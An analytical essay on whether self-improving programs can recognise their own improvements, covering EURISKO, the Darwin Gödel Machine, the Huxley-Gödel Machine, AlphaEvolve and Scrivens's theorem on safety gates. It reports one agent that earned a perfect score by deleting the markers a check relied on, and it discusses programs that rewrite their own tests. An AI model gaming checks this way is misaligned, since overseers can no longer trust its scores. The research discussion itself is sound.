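*Let's reimplement EURISKO!* replied that related abilities tend to go together, so the test can stop early. Version N could give version N+1 programming tasks that are hard for version N to solve but easy for it to check. For example, a program that can't invent a faster way to sort a list can still run someone else's method, confirm that the output is in order, and time the run. Writing version N+2 is also a programming task, so if version N+1 does well on many others, it will probably do well on that one.

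Dairy cattle breeders face a similar regress. They want a bull whose descendants stay productive for many generations, but they judge it by its daughters' milk yield. This works because milk yield is partly inherited. The regress rules out a conclusive test of self-improvement, but programming tests can still be useful, depending on how closely skill at them correlates with skill at self-modification. Researchers can measure that correlation.

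### EURISKO's record

In 2009 the main example available was EURISKO's success at Traveller, a game in which players design a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion credits. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson 1984) describes how the program prepared. It began with 146 concepts, such as "acceleration" and "energy gun", and gave each a numerical worth. It then designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and adjusted the designs and the concepts' worths. The worth of "energy gun" fell from 500 to 100 when it turned out that ships could easily carry enough armour to resist such guns.

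After about 10,000 battles, EURISKO had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and lightly armed. Most human players brought about 20 agile ships with one enormous gun each. In its first battle at the 1981 tournament, EURISKO lost 50 ships, but its opponent lost 19 of its 20 ships. EURISKO won the tournament, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

The program's contribution to this is less clear. Lenat read the results each morning, encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes. He gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%. Hobby Pages (2025), a gaming blog, reports that the unnamed runner-up in 1981 had a similar fleet without EURISKO's few specialist ships. If so, someone may have found much of the strategy without the program.

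The complaint that only Lenat had seen the code no longer holds. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, reports finding it in 2023 in a public archive of Stanford files, and another user has since run it almost unchanged. But reproducing the Traveller wins would take more than running the program, because Lenat's nightly corrections were part of the method. The wins also can't show whether EURISKO benefited from changing its own rules of thumb. That would require comparing it with a version that couldn't change them.

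### What a test costs

Suppose the current version of a program solves 50% of all tasks of some kind and a new version solves 60%. A tester doesn't know these rates and can only run both versions on a sample. A common standard allows a 5% risk of approving a version that is no better, and asks for an 80% chance of approving one that really is better by the stated amount. If each version gets its own random sample, the number of tasks per version is about

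n = 6.2 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two success rates, and 6.2 follows from the 5% and the 80%.

| Current version | New version | Tasks needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | about 300 |
| 50% | 55% | about 1,200 |
| 50% | 52% | about 7,700 |

Small improvements therefore take many tasks to detect, which matters for a program meant to improve through many small steps. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number needed. If the versions get different results on only 10% of tasks, about 1,500 tasks are enough to detect a two-point difference.

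A program that tests many versions also has to allow for luck. At the 5% significance level, about four out of 80 versions that are no better will pass. If 80 identical versions each had an even chance of solving each of 60 tasks, the best would typically score about 65%. Testing that version again on new tasks would show that its high score was luck.

Even a very large test supports a conclusion only about tasks like the ones in it. A version that does better on 7,700 repairs to Python programs may do worse on programs in another language, and the formula does not measure that risk.

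### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Real self-improving systems don't have to judge every possible modification. Moser and colleagues point out that automated research loops have limited computing budgets and finite lists of candidates, so they can run every candidate and compare the scores.

Sakana AI's Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the original Gödel machine's idea of a program that rewrites its own code, but uses a benchmark instead of a proof to judge changes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a single coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The language model stayed fixed, so the agent could change only the code around it.

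In each of 80 rounds, an agent from the archive examined a log of one of its failures, proposed an improvement and edited its own code. The new agent joined the archive if it could still edit code. Any agent in the archive could become a parent, though the system favoured those with high scores and few offspring.

The researchers tested in stages to save money. Each new agent first attempted 10 tasks, and those that could still edit code attempted 50 more. On SWE-bench, only agents that solved over 40% of these and ranked in the top two went on to another 140. Sixty SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. At that price, the 7,700 tasks needed to detect a two-point gain would cost about $45,000 per version, twice the cost of the whole 80-round run.

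The gains were large enough to detect with fewer tasks. The best agent solved 50.0% of the 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes look like ordinary good engineering. One let the agent replace specific text instead of overwriting the whole file, and another made it try again if it had edited only the test files.

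Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed to find out what caused the gains. The Polyglot scores in this table are for a 50-task subset.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent writes every new version | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

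The comparison with the run in which the original agent wrote every version is the most relevant to rwallace's regress. If better programmers were no better at writing their successors, the choice of writer should have made no difference, but the full system scored 11 points higher on SWE-bench. About 51% of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent wrote them all.

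However, the figure was also 32.5% when the system always built on its latest version, so self-modification without the archive brought no such benefit. The SWE-bench comparison seems to rest on one run of each system, so a lucky change in an early round could account for some of the difference. On Polyglot, where tests are cheap, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

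Zhang and colleagues then tried the best agents in conditions they had not been developed for.

| Developed on | Tried with | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot tasks | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | SWE-bench tasks | 20.0% | 24.5% |
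| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements are general. This is convincing for the agent developed on SWE-bench, which did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent developed there. It is much less convincing for the Polyglot agent. The same edits to its code more than doubled its score with o3-mini but raised it by only about one point with either Claude model, and its gain on SWE-bench could be due to chance.

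A system can also raise its score without getting better. In a separate experiment meant to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they hadn't used, one version got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the check relied on.

### Judging a version by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent with a high coding score will also be good at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this by correlating each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was between 0.29 and 0.41 on 60 SWE-bench tasks, depending on how they weighted the agents, and slightly under 0.4 on Polyglot.

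So the correlation that the reply to rwallace relied on exists but is weak. At 0.4, it accounts for only 16% of the variation in how well an agent's descendants do. The true relationship may be stronger, because scores based on 60 tasks or fewer are noisy, and noise lowers the measured correlation.

Wang and colleagues' system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scores an agent by the share of tests that it and all its descendants have passed. Suppose agent A passes 6 tests out of 10 and its descendants pass 12 out of 40, while agent B passes 4 out of 10 and its descendants pass 30 out of 40. A does better than B on its own, but with descendants included, the pass rate is 36% for A and 68% for B, so the system is more likely to build on B.

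This is the cattle breeders' method, and it partly resolves the regress. The system measures an agent's ability to produce good successors by letting it produce some and testing them on ordinary coding tasks. To check the method, the researchers estimated each agent's ability without using the branch that contained its most successful descendant. The estimates correlated with that descendant's score at 0.51 to 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 to 0.87 on Polyglot. They are available only after an agent has had descendants, so they can't be used to judge a new version.

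Wang and colleagues also proved that a system could make the same choices as a Gödel machine if it had an exact measure of how good each agent's best descendant would be. Their theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests can be repeated under identical conditions, that proofs use no resources and that every modification uses the same amount. These assumptions suit a coding benchmark, but they exclude the case that led Schmidhuber to prefer proof, a machine with one life that can't go back and try something else.

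The evidence that this system finds better agents is weak. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, its best agent scored 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine's scored 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The saving in computing time is clearer, at 517 processor-hours compared with 1,231.

In a larger run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised an agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The improved agent then scored 40.1% on 207 unseen tasks from a related benchmark, compared with 34.8% for the initial agent. The gain is encouraging, but a tester would need about 1,000 tasks per version to detect a difference of that size reliably.

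Wang and colleagues call the agent "human-level" because of a further test with a larger language model, GPT-5. On all 300 tasks of the related benchmark, including 93 that the agent had already seen, it scored 57.0%, and the best officially checked agent designed by people scored 56.7%. On the 207 unseen tasks, it scored 47.8% and the human-designed agent scored 48.3%. Each difference is one task, so either agent could really be several points better than the other.

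### Tasks with an exact check

Some tests don't rely on samples. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each result, and the best programs become starting points for further changes. The system found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on work from 1969. Anyone can confirm with a single algebraic check that the new method gives the right answer for all of the infinitely many possible pairs of grids.

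AlphaEvolve also rewrote part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models, which AlphaEvolve uses. That part ran 23% faster, and total training time fell by 1%. Algebra can confirm that the rewritten software computes the same thing, but its speed had to be measured on real chips, and the code might be slower on other hardware.

Mathematics is the clearest case of a subject whose results can be checked exactly. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody had to read all the lines or trust Claude's reasoning.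 The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A program that works on mathematics can check its own answers without observing the outside world. One participant in the EURISKO discussion proposed limiting a self-improving AI to mathematics and self-modification, with proofs as its only output, but thought it probably wouldn't work. Proof checking now gives such a system very reliable feedback.

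However, checking proofs does not by itself show that a new version is a better mathematician. Suppose the old version proves 50 theorems out of 100 and the new one proves 60 out of another 100 of the same kind. The checker's verdict on each proof is certain, but the new version may have been given easier theorems. To predict which version will do better on the next hundred, the tester needs to try each on about 300 theorems, just as with software repairs. Someone also has to decide which theorems are worth proving.

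rwallace had allowed for tasks of this kind, with the example of an indexing algorithm that has a formal specification. What has changed is how much such tasks cover. In 2009 it would have been easy to dismiss them as a minor exception, but they now include some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

### What Google DeepMind reports

The research systems improve small agents on fixed benchmarks. AI companies use AI to help build entire models, but in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that this had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. An internal index of the models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to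 more computing power and organisational investment.

In an interview the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International, which describes Kavukcuoglu as the lab's chief, reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

These statements conflict less than they seem to. If each gain takes more work than the last, AI could do a growing share of the work while progress stayed steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have used "recursive self-improvement" in the broad sense METR describes, which covers any feedback from better models to faster research. The October report is stronger evidence about speed because it gives measurements. But it lacks the kind of control Zhang and colleagues used, since no one can rerun a year of the lab's work without AI.

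Neither statement describes a program that judges its successors by itself. If people steer most code changes, they also supply much of the judgement about which changes are worth making. A faster laboratory would be evidence that AI can help with such work, but not that AI can do without experiments.

### Scrivens's theorem

Even if each test is reliable, mistakes can add up over a long series of modifications. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Arsenios Scrivens considers a gate that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to its own parameters. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens wants two things:

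- The sum of all the δₙ is finite, which keeps the total risk limited.
- The sum of all the TPRₙ is infinite, so that the system never stops accepting good changes.

Scrivens proves that a gate that classifies changes by their measured features can't achieve both, given these assumptions:

- The risk δₙ falls at least as fast as c/nᵖ, where c is a constant and p is greater than 1.
- Safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that any set of results that safe changes sometimes produce can also come from unsafe ones, and a standard measure of the difference between them is finite.
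- The results of safe changes follow the same distribution at every step, and so do the results of unsafe ones.
- The changes are continuous adjustments to numbers, not choices from a finite list.

The proof depends on an inequality that holds at every step:

TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

C is a constant and β is a number between 0 and 1, and both depend on how much the safe and unsafe changes overlap. If δₙ is 1/n² and β is 3/4, then TPRₙ is at most C/n^1.5, and these bounds add up to a finite total. The gate becomes so strict that it eventually accepts hardly any changes.

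Suppose, for example, that the gate gives each change a score, and that the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of the same width, with the safe ones averaging one standard deviation higher. A gate strict enough to accept only one in a million unsafe changes would accept only about 87 in a million safe ones. A verifier that could prove half of the safe changes safe would accept 500,000 in a million safe changes and no unsafe ones.

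Scrivens writes about safety, but the impossibility proof relies only on the overlap, so it would also apply to a gate meant to separate improvements from bugs.

Scrivens lists several exceptions to the theorem. If the risk falls more slowly, for example as 1/(n × (ln n)²), an ideal gate might meet both conditions, though it would still accept far fewer good changes than a verifier over any practical number of steps. The theorem also may not apply to discrete changes, such as code edits like those of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

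A more important limitation is the assumption that the evidence about each change never improves. A tester can improve it by running more tasks. In the example of 60% against 50%, about 300 tasks per version gave a 5% risk of approving a version that was no better. Keeping the same 80% chance of approving the better version, it takes about 1,500 tasks per version to reduce that risk to one in a million, and about 3,000 to reduce it to one in a trillion.

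So a program that tests each new version slightly more thoroughly than the last can limit its total risk and still keep accepting large improvements. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the extra tests make the results of good and bad changes overlap less and less. But however many tests the program runs, this works only if they represent the conditions it will later face, and they may still miss a rare catastrophic fault.

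The companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), reports that all 18 types of classifier tested failed to meet the two conditions. In the systems measured, safe and unsafe changes differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so it is unsurprising that the classifiers failed. They also failed in controlled cases with a difference of up to two standard deviations.

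Scrivens's alternative to a classifier is a verifier that starts from a version known to be safe by some margin. If moving the parameters by a given distance can change the behaviour by at most a fixed multiple of that distance, then every small enough change is safe. Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, with 147,456 adjustable parameters, and counted a change as safe if a measure of the model's error in predicting text stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes within the permitted distance passed.

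However, Scrivens estimated the fixed multiple from 100 random trials and increased it fivefold as a precaution. The proof depends on this estimate, so at this scale the verifier also depends on testing. The proof also shows only that a small change does no serious harm, so a version within the permitted distance could still be slightly worse than the one it replaces.

### Testing and rwallace's conclusion

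rwallace concluded not only that a program can't recognise improvements by inspecting itself, but that strong recursive self-improvement is "a figment of the imagination". The experiments support the narrower claim much better than the broader one.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents examined their own code and failures before making each change, and presumably proposed only changes that looked helpful. Yet nearly half of the agents they produced could no longer edit code properly. The language model was from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. Still, the system found out which changes helped by running them, which fits the premise that improvement depends on the world. The Polyglot agent's small gains with Claude also fit that premise.

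But the system did all this in a sandbox, and its agents became better at producing working successors. By rwallace's regress argument, they should not have. The argument omits the fact that a test can give useful evidence without measuring every later generation. A weak correlation between coding and self-modification was enough for progress, at least over 80 rounds, because the archive let the system go back to earlier agents when a promising one had poor descendants.

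The sandbox's tasks came from real software projects, so they carried information about the faults that programmers encounter and the repairs they accept. The sandbox therefore also wasn't isolated from the world in the sense that matters to rwallace's argument. A sealed computer with a benchmark is like the coin-guessing program with a stored record of the coins, which is useful but may be out of date.

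rwallace had also objected that any self-modifying system relies on a layer that stays fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine does, because its agents can't change how it selects parents or maintains the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including Hyperagents, that can edit their own procedure for making modifications. Freedom to edit more of the system doesn't remove the need for a standard of success. If a program can also rewrite its tests, a higher score no longer shows that it has improved.

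One way to deal with a changing world is to keep testing a program after it goes into use. A participant in the EURISKO discussion suggested building a "self-testing adaptive gizmo" that finds the right settings for itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a recent example, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while repairing software. This approach doesn't require knowing in advance which version will be best everywhere, but it does require feedback from the current task.
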